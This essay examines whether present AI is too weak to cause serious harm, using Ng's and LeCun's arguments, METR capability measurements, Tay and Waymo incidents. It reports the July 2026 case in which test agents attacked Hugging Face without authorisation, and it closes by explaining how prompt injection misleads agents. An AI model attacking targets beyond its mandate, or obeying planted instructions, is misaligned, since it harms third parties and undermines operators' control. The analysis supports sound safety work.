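# Is Current AI Too Weak to Be a Serious Threat?

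## The view that AI is still too weak to be dangerous

AI safety research and policy aim to prevent artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether through misuse or through the systems' own behavior. For more than a decade, some prominent computer scientists have argued that most of this worry is premature. They say that present systems are too limited to cause large-scale harm, that people cause most of the trouble, and that the dangers that alarm safety researchers are too far off to plan for. Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, has defended versions of this view since 2015. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar case in 2023.

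### The argument in five premises

Sceptics seldom lay the view out step by step, and few of them hold every part of it. In order, the steps are these:

1. Present AI systems lack the capability to do serious harm.
2. The trouble comes from people, so AI needs protection from people more than people need protection from AI.
3. What AI itself does wrong is produce offensive text.
4. The graver dangers are speculative and will not arrive in the near term.
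5. Work on those dangers can therefore wait.

The conclusion of the sceptical argument is that there is no good reason to worry about the safety of near-term AI, meaning the systems in use now or likely within about three years.

### Models, agents and kinds of harm

A model is the core software of an AI system. Engineers train it on large amounts of data until it can answer requests with text, code or images. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label shifts to newer models over time. In early December 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a frontier model in *AI #197*.

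An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal. It can send an email, run code or log in to a server itself, whereas with a model that has no tools, a person decides what to do with the answer.

AI can cause harm through misuse, accidents or unauthorised actions. In misuse, a person intends the harm and uses AI to bring it about, as when a criminal has a model write code for breaking into a bank. In an accident, nobody intends harm and the system fails at its task, as when medical software recommends the wrong dose to a doctor. An unauthorised action is something an AI agent does that its operator did not ask for or permit, and the agent may do it very competently.

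The best-known example of an unauthorised action is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, objects to calling such cases "rogue". The agents had been told to hack and hacked the wrong thing, which Gyges calls a reasonable mistake. Even on that reading, the attack fits the definition, because OpenAI had not asked for an attack on that target and the definition does not require malice or a will of the machine's own.

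European law covers both misuse and loss of control. Constantin (2026) points out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that a single recital (an explanatory paragraph) of the EU AI Act lists lowered barriers to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons alongside failures of control and models that copy themselves.

Serious harm means death or injury, or major damage to organisations, infrastructure or many people. Catastrophe is serious harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, up to extinction. Most serious harms fall far short of that. People on both sides often treat an argument about one as if it settled the other. Even if a sceptic shows that extinction is very unlikely, AI might still be able to shut down a hospital's computers. Critics make the same mistake when they cite a break-in at a company as proof that humanity is in danger.

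### How the view has changed since 2015

The image most closely tied to this view is Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. By the end of February 2015, while he was at the Chinese search company Baidu, he had told an interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on that problem. People might one day colonise Mars, crowd it and die from its pollution, but that was hundreds of years away and he saw no productive way to work on it yet. He also thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had already processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence, he said, but still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

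Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he applied it to killer robots but did not object to committees studying them, so long as he did not have to sit on one. That is milder than premise 5, since it leaves the work to other people instead of putting it off. He was harsher in an answer on the question site Quora. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". On all three occasions he named job losses as the more pressing problem.

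His technical reason, given on Quora, was that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and that labelled examples were scarce. He added that his colleagues hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, but none of them could predict when it would come. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is centuries away. The large language models of the 2020s do most of their learning from unlabelled text, so this limit did not last long.

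Plenty of working researchers had doubts of their own in early 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. In February and March of that year an interviewer held long conversations with 97 of them about the future of AI and its risks. Ninety-two came from the authors of submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five through informal recommendations. Three-quarters of the 97 said at some point that humanity would eventually build advanced AI, roughly a system general enough to take over all current human jobs, while 22 per cent thought it never would. Within the group that expected it, the answers ran as follows:

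| Expected arrival of advanced AI | Share of those who expected it |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 32% |
| In 50 to 200 years | 40% |
| In more than 200 years | 18% |
| Very uncertain | 28% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some people gave more than one answer. Only about a quarter of all the interviewees gave a date within 50 years.

The interviewees were split over the argument that a highly intelligent system would fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, which researchers call the alignment problem. Seventeen said misuse concerned them more than misalignment, and 11 said advanced AI was less dangerous than other large risks. Of the 55 who answered whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Some of the others had different priorities, and some wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems first.

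These numbers are a rough record of opinion in 2022. The interviewer defined advanced AI loosely and was less likely to ask about alignment work when someone had already rejected the arguments for it, so 13 out of 55 probably overstates interest in that work. The 17 people counted as concerned about misuse raised it in conversation, and asking everyone directly might have found more. Since 2022, forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved earlier.

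The dispute reached a much wider public in 2023, when many leaders of the field, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and war. Ng replied on Twitter that he did not get it. According to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*, he did accept more risks than premise 3 allows, including bias, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power.

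That October LeCun told the Financial Times that current models could not plan or truly reason. Business Insider quoted him as saying that debate about existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design that could rival even a cat at learning. Gizmodo reported that in the same interview he compared regulating AI now to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. LeCun's argument is easier to test than the Mars comparison because it names abilities that the systems lack, and other people can check whether they still lack them.

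Ng's fullest statement of the case followed in December 2023. In testimony for the US Senate, Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, tried to put a number on the chance that AI takes over and causes human extinction within 100 years. He broke the scenario into steps and gave each a probability:

- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
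- The other leading systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill every human, perhaps through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplied together, these come to 1 in 10 million. Ng offered the calculation as a hypothetical illustration of the method and called some of his assumptions debatable, but he said he believed the risk was vanishingly small.

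Breaking a vague fear into steps is a good idea because it gives critics something definite to dispute. But multiplying the figures gives the right answer only if each one is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened. If the leading systems are trained in similar ways, whatever made one of them go wrong might well affect the rest, and the second figure would have to rise. The product is also very sensitive to the guesses behind it. Making each of the three figures ten times larger raises the result from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000.

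The sum also covers only extinction. Ng treated cyberattacks and biological weapons separately. He thought defenders had the advantage against cyberattacks, but he called it a realistic risk that a state might use advanced AI to attack a regional bank that had nothing comparable to defend itself. He reported that most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think a bioweapon would remain hard to make even with AI. He then asked for more money for federal agencies to work out how likely such scenarios are. So Ng, who had made the Mars comparison, was by then recommending a kind of safety work, for catastrophic harms as well as lesser ones.

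Some sceptics' arguments do not depend on AI being weak. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They count both as normal technologies, even though both transformed societies. They reject the picture of AI as akin to a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Someone can accept this view and still expect AI to be powerful enough to do damage.

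Ng's own position has moved in this direction. In September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin reported. In the same interview he granted that AI carries real risks, including cybersecurity, according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. In his latest remarks, made in New Delhi on 22 October 2026, he described the Hugging Face attack as a set of engineering problems, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). He compared AI with aviation, where nobody controls aeroplanes perfectly but engineers made them safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, and said AI is now in the middle of that process. He also accused companies of exaggerating the danger to win publicity, investors and rules that hold back their competitors. If he is right, that is a reason to trust the companies'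 warnings less, but the warnings could still be true.

The aviation comparison is very different from the Mars one, because an airliner can kill hundreds of people and is safe because of a great deal of safety work. Gyges reaches a similar position by a different argument. Gyges argues that people can unplug any present AI because it constantly depends on human electricity, hardware and maintenance, and that the remedy for agents that get out of hand is to make companies monitor them, as society already does with airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants. Gyges also suggests that getting AI to follow instructions may no longer be a hard problem because the work on it succeeded, which is a reason to have started that work early.

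### Which premises carry the conclusion

Premise 4 is the clearest of several premises that can be true while the conclusion is false. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to the Mars comparison in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thought the analogy was false, because humanity is already putting huge resources into more capable AI. A closer parallel, he wrote, would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there.

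The asteroid analogy does not fully answer Ng's argument. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, whereas part of Ng's objection in 2015 was that he could not see what useful work on such distant AI would consist of. That objection is reasonable when nobody can yet describe the machines in question. It is weaker once existing systems show the feared behaviour on a small scale, because researchers can then experiment on them. The interviewees of 2022 who asked for examples in current systems were applying much the same test.

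Even if premise 2 is entirely true, it can count in favour of safety work. If people are the source of the trouble, a more capable model gives them a more capable tool, and much of what safety researchers do is keep that tool from doing harm. The idea that AI is what needs protecting owes a lot to cases like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into abusive posts in 2016, where the damage was mostly words. Ng gave the premise a more careful form in New Delhi, arguing that nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it, so the people who drive the AI should be held responsible. This is a sensible rule about blame, and it would stop companies from hiding behind their software, but it doesn't make the harm any smaller. Unlike a hammer, an agent may also take hundreds of steps of its own between a person's instruction and the result.

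Premise 3 is nearly true by definition for a chatbot without tools, which can produce only text, though a working recipe for a weapon is also text. We can infer little about agents from this premise.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 1. Premises 4 and 5 concern only the graver dangers, so even if both are true, they don't rule out that near-term AI could cause deaths or cripple a company. Only a lasting lack of capability would rule that out. Premise 1 describes present systems, but the conclusion covers about the next three years, so the argument also needs the unstated assumption that systems will stay too weak for that long.

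## What it means for a system to be too weak

Premise 1 is hard to test until its defenders say what kind of weakness they mean. A system may have low general intelligence and so handle new problems badly outside a few familiar fields. It may lack a specific capability, such as driving a car. It may be unreliable, often failing at tasks it can do. Or it may have little access to the world, because nobody has connected it to the internet, to machinery or to money.

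A system can be weak in any of these ways and still be dangerous. WannaCry, a malicious program with no general intelligence, infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (Live Science, *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*). Password-guessing software is unreliable because nearly every guess is wrong, but a thief needs only one right guess. A chatbot without tools has no access to a laboratory, but a person who follows its instructions may have access to one.

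An AI system's lack of a capability protects people only from harms that require that capability. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, recently asked models to design new tests for other AI systems. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is a real gap in research judgment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need to be good at designing tests.

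Unlike the other three, access depends on whoever deploys the system. A company can connect a model to its email and servers in an afternoon, without any improvement in the model. A model's good safety record as a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it will be safe as an agent. Live Science argues that the most worrying systems may be incomplete ones that people put in charge of critical infrastructure, since these could do harm out of ignorance.

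### LeCun's comparison with a cat

LeCun's argument is about general intelligence. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that AI would have to reach the level of cats and dogs before it reached the level of humans, and that it was nowhere near. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, a summary of his October 2024 interview with the Wall Street Journal, he thinks cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning. He said that the best AI models had none of these. In his view, they only predict the next word of a text, and they seem to reason because they have memorised so much.

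LeCun has also tried to show that the problem is not size. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes his calculation that a cat's brain has 1.6 trillion connections, based on about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each. He treats these as the equivalent of a language model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. By unofficial accounts, OpenAI's GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or about 1.76 trillion in total. If the two are the same size and the cat is still smarter, he argued, the models lack "something conceptually big".

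This part of the argument is weak because counting connections doesn't settle much in either direction. Language Log points out that a biological connection, together with the cells it joins, is much more complicated than a single parameter. The models may therefore still be far smaller than a cat's brain in the respects that matter, and size could explain some of the gap. Readers of the blog raised the opposite problem, that much of a cat's brain handles movement, sight and hearing, which a language model doesn't need.

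LeCun's list of missing abilities does not depend on the arithmetic, and some parts of it have held up better than others. Recent evidence weakens his claim about planning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) classifies a sample of failed attempts by two OpenAI models. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its 31 failures. The 2024 model o1 did so in 2 of 32, though it gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Newer models finish software projects that take skilled people many hours, which seems hard to do without some planning. But none of these tasks involves the physical world, so LeCun may still be right that a cat understands it better than these models do.

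In May 2024, LeCun used the cat comparison to answer a researcher who was leaving OpenAI and had called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. A cat is a reasonable yardstick for that dispute, but LeCun did not say that present AI can do very little. In the Wall Street Journal interview, he called it a very powerful tool and described its impact on Meta as enormous.

### Harm without general intelligence

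The sceptical argument requires the further assumption that a system that is not generally intelligent is not dangerous. But many harmful things have no general intelligence. One commenter on the Slashdot story noted that a coronavirus is far dumber than a cat. A virus can do little more than enter cells and copy itself, but that is enough to cause a pandemic. WannaCry was just as limited, but it shut down services that hospitals relied on.

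WannaCry's intelligence came from people, as a sceptic can point out. Live Science traces core elements of the program to the US National Security Agency, so it applied the skill of expert programmers in places they never intended. But this does little to support premise 1. If software can store expert skill and apply it where no expert is present, a model trained on a great deal of expert writing might do so too, and more flexibly.

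A more serious flaw in the comparison with a virus is that a virus spreads by itself, whereas people can unplug a frontier model, as Gyges argues. That is a good reason to doubt that such a model could take lasting control from humanity. It is less reassuring about a break-in, because the attacker may have copied or wiped the files before anyone thinks to cut the power.

LeCun himself argues that great intelligence does not make a system dangerous. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", with Einstein as an example of a brilliant man who was neither rich nor powerful. If he is right, we can't assume that a system is safe because it lacks intelligence. We have to ask what any system can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to.

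General intelligence still affects how much harm a system could do. To take control from humanity and keep it, a system would have to handle unforeseen obstacles for a long time while people tried to stop it. A program can lock a hospital's files without that ability. LeCun's cat comparison is therefore a much better answer to fears of an AI takeover than to fears of serious harm. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, said he hoped LeCun was right but did not think governments should leave the public's protection to competition and profit.

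### How METR measures what models can do

Specific capabilities and reliability are easier to measure than general intelligence, and METR's time horizon combines the two. It expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. In the original version, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and had professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of them. The average time of the successful attempts became the length of the task. These are some examples:

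| Time a skilled person needs | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the file that contains a script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster |

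The researchers then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and counted each run as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so they fitted a curve to the results of each agent:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The other two values, h and β, come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

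The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent has an 80% chance of success, comes from the same curve. With natural logarithms, it equals h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in practice. Models that sometimes complete a hard task still fail too often at tasks of moderate length for anyone to rely on them.

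The same model can look very capable or very weak depending on how often we expect it to succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A curve through those two points would put the 99% horizon at only about four minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, and METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and because a few faulty tasks could distort them.

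A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works; agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR compares its agents with people who are new to a project, so the horizon does not mean that an agent matches an experienced employee over two working days. When Kwa and colleagues tried real repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

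The horizon also applies mainly to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other tasks, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, and found very different horizons in different fields. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A single time horizon therefore cannot show that a model is weak, or strong, at everything.

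### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had when it tested Mythos Preview. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains the difficulty in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), using an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, as an example. Cotra writes that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often had to guess how long people would take to do the long ones. The best models also succeed at almost everything in the suite, so there are few failures for estimating the task length at which their success rate drops to half. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

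Shorter horizons are uncertain too, though less so. METR's method treats the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. He found that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. The horizons' growth rate hardly changed.

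The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

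For Mythos Preview, the 80% figure is probably more trustworthy because METR has more tasks in that range. The 50% figure is best treated as a lower limit. METR has since changed its tests. In September, METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 with just five tasks and asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, updated METR's capability measurements. According to Newsroom America, it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found continued rapid gains in some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. For instance, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, said the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

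Results from real workplaces are much less impressive than those from METR's suite. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents had completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

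Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest sceptical case from such data. He calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear instructions and broken tools. He attributes the difference from benchmark results to benchmarks using tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, whereas real work is messy. Kwa and colleagues had also found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

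This is good evidence that AI is still far from replacing researchers, but weaker evidence that it cannot do harm, because some harmful tasks are more like benchmarks than like office work. An attacker can tell at once whether a password works or whether they have gained access to a server, without anyone having to judge the quality of the work. Real targets have defenders and surprises that a test may lack, so benchmark figures could still overstate an attacker's chances. But a low success rate is also less of a problem for an attacker than for an employer.

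### What ten tries can do

Suppose a system succeeds at a task in 30 per cent of its tries, and each try is independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 97 per cent. The chance that it succeeds all ten times is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million.

An unreliable system can be too weak for honest work but good enough for an attack, because honest users usually have to answer for every failure, while attackers can often ignore theirs. An accountant who gives the system ten tax returns needs all ten done correctly, but a criminal who has it try ten times to break into a company may need only one success.

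The difference depends on whether failures have minor consequences and whether success is easy to recognise, more than on whether the user is honest. A programmer with a good automatic test can also let an agent try ten times and keep the version that passes. If an attack takes ten steps that must all work, each with a 30 per cent chance of success and no second try, the attacker is as badly off as the accountant. If the attacker can try each step up to ten times, the chance of completing all ten rises to about 75 per cent.

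A failed attempt can set an attacker back or expose them. Someone who tries to make a poison may use up scarce materials, lose weeks of work or poison themselves. If every failed break-in has an even chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good, the chance that the attacker ever gets in drops from 97 to about 46 per cent. Good monitoring thus makes an unreliable attacker much less dangerous, even when the AI is just as capable.

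Tries may also not be independent. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More tries will not help on a task where a model always fails. In the extreme case, a system that succeeds 30 per cent of the time on average would always succeed against 30 per cent of targets and never against the others. Ten tries at one target would then have the same 30 per cent chance of success as one try. An attacker who doesn't mind which company to rob can get around this by trying ten different companies, which brings the chance of at least one success back to about 97 per cent if their weaknesses are unrelated.

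Some developers now report how often a model succeeds on every one of several attempts. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five independent attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That is the right kind of figure for an employer, but to judge the danger from a hacking tool we would want the share of tasks at which it succeeded at least once, which can be much higher.

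### When people trust unreliable systems

A system's weakness can itself be a source of danger, because a failure can do damage if someone acts on it. In October 2026 the media scholar Nolan Higdon argued in Random Lengths News that warnings about superhuman machines overrate AI. In his view the systems are not intelligent at all, and the danger comes from people who let them make decisions that intelligent humans used to make.

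Galactica, an AI research assistant for scientists built at Meta under LeCun, is a mild example. Gizmodo recounts that Meta took it offline in November 2022 after scientists found that it cited papers wrongly and made up journals. Little harm came of it, because the users were experts who checked. The same fault in a tool that recommends drug doses could kill someone if the doctor did not check.

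Whether people check a system's work depends partly on how good the system seems. Few people rely on a tool that is wrong half the time. If it is right 99 times in 100, people may stop checking, and a thousand decisions will then contain about ten errors that nobody is looking for. Higher reliability can therefore increase total harm for a while if trust grows faster than the system improves. Fluent writing makes this worse because a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. Live Science expects some executives to mistake fluency for dependable work and dismiss staff too early, losing knowledge that the company has nowhere else.

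Higdon's column is an argument and gives no data on how often such failures happen. Calling the systems unintelligent explains only some of the trouble, since an agent that breaks into a well-defended company clearly has some skill. His worry is compatible with the worry about attackers because the two concern different tasks. A model can be skilled enough at hacking to help a criminal but too unreliable at medicine to advise a doctor, and a company may sell it for both kinds of work.

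## Whether AI needs protection from people

Sceptics who say that AI needs protection from people may mean that people corrupt or attack AI systems. They may also mean that people misuse AI against other people, although in that case the victims need the protection. Some scholars ask whether machines deserve protection for their own sake, but the answer does not affect whether AI can do serious harm.

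People often infer that an AI that strangers can corrupt in a day must be too weak to hurt anyone. The usual example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A later section covers deliberate misuse.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company meant it as entertainment and as an experiment in conversation. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) traces Tay's technology to XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot already popular in China. Microsoft trained Tay on public data and on material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. It promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," and Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its replies to each person.

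Anyone on Twitter could help to teach Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. Users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan soon swapped tips on how to make it repeat racist statements. Within hours it was praising Hitler, repeating a white-supremacist slogan and insulting Zoe Quinn, a video-game designer who was already the target of a harassment campaign. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours. By then it had posted more than 93,000 tweets, or more than one a second, which was far too many for staff to check by hand.

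Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologised on 25 March in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He said the company was deeply sorry for the tweets and that they did not represent Microsoft or how it had designed Tay. His team had built in filters, run user studies and tested Tay under many conditions, but "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability". He called this a critical oversight and took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. Vanian (2016) noted in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Lee did not explain what the oversight was. Lee also argued that developers cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test and had to withdraw it again almost at once.

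### How Tay came to look innocent

Lee's apology blamed both the attackers and a flaw in Microsoft's preparation, but the press mostly remembered the attackers. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, had three people classify 56 news stories about the case in Spanish and English. They found that:

- 40 per cent of the stories held Twitter users responsible, and 17 per cent held Microsoft responsible.
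- 33 per cent treated Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that its abusers had harmed.
- 12 per cent counted women or the ethnic and religious groups that Tay had insulted among those harmed.

The sample is small and consists mainly of newspapers widely read in Spain, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. But similar language appeared in the English-speaking technology press from the start. The day after the launch, Loukides wrote in *Learning from Tay* (2016) that Tay's innocence, like any newborn child's, had not lasted long. Microsoft had built Tay to sound like a young person, which probably encouraged such language. Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay and found two broad reactions. Some users saw a naive victim of human nastiness, while others saw a threat and brought up the Terminator films. NPR's headline *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready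 Yet* (2016) came close to the sceptical inference.

Microsoft was also partly responsible for Tay's offensive posts. Developers usually stop chatbots from repeating certain words, but Tay apparently had no such safeguard, according to NPR. It did give stock answers on a few sensitive topics, so Lee's claim about filters may be true, but there were evidently too few of them. Tay could also be offensive without a campaign to provoke it. A reporter for MIT Technology Review got a crude remark about rape from Tay by doubting that it could summarise an encyclopaedia entry.

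XiaoIce, which ran on technology similar to Tay's, caused no comparable scandal. Vanian attributes this to China's heavily censored internet, where the chatbot met little offensive language and the authorities would probably have stopped anyone who tried to teach it some. If that is right, neither the software nor human nature alone explains what happened with Tay. Microsoft took a system that imitated the people around it and put it on a site known for harassment. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2017) argues that developers of software that learns from the public have a greater duty of care than developers of ordinary software.

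Sceptics are right that people set out to corrupt Tay and that the harm was mostly verbal. But the people who suffered were Quinn and the others Tay abused. A better filter would have protected them as well as protecting Tay from its users, so the two needs did not compete in this case, contrary to Premise 2.

### Attacks on driverless cars

Some people attack AI systems physically. On 11 July 2026, a man climbed onto a driverless Waymo taxi at a busy crossing in East Hollywood and tore parts out of it while traffic stopped around him. Police arrested him on suspicion of vandalism, according to IBTimes Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*. In Denver, police think one man has thrown eggs at Waymo cars about 30 times since the service opened there in September, Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The police are not sure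 they can charge him with a crime.

Those incidents fit premise 2 fairly well, since the machine was the target and could do nothing about it. The situation is different when the car has passengers. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco spent six minutes punching the windows of a Waymo and screaming at its three passengers for "giving money to a robot". According to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, the cars do not move while a person is standing too close. The company's support staff told the passengers to stay inside and did not drive the car away by remote control. The car left only when the attacker had moved far enough away.

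A rule that protects pedestrians had trapped the passengers. Anyone who knows how the car will behave can use its caution against the people in it. When people depend on a machine, an attack on it can harm them too. The incident doesn't show that driverless cars are more dangerous than taxis with drivers. After five people on electric bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, another passenger told the Times that he felt safer without a driver, who might have panicked and tried to make him hand over his wallet.

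### Why agents are still easy to mislead

Tay picked up bad language because it learned from the public while it was running. Developers generally don't let strangers retrain today's leading models this way. AI agents have a different weakness, called prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in material the agent will process, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

The weakness comes from the way language models take in text. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise the day's email. The software around the model sends it the manager's request and a list of the tools it can use. The model calls a tool to fetch the emails, and the software runs it and sends their text back to the model. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that the model receives all of this as a single stream. Developers put markers between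 the parts, but the markers don't reliably stop the model from treating a sentence in an email as an order.

A clerk would have the same difficulty if the boss's instructions and the mail arrived on one sheet in the same type. The clerk could usually guess which sentences came from the boss, and so can a model, but an attacker can write text designed to make them guess wrong.

Older software had a similar problem with databases, where attackers could slip commands into a form meant for names and addresses. Programmers learned to send commands and data separately, so the database never treats a name as a command. Nobody has found an equally dependable separation for language models, which are useful largely because they can act on instructions in ordinary language wherever these appear.

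Rescorla writes in a working draft dated 26 July 2026 that nobody knows how to defend robustly against prompt injection. Researchers have published many defences, and others have published ways to break them. He sees reasons to think a full defence may be impossible with the present design of language models. Current best practice, he writes, is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. Such limits can stop an agent from sending out private files, but they can't stop a hidden instruction from slanting a summary or recommendation that a person then trusts.

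The draft is one security specialist's reading of the research, and it gives no estimate of how often attacks on agents succeed in everyday use. It is good evidence that the problem is unsolved, but not that losses are already large.

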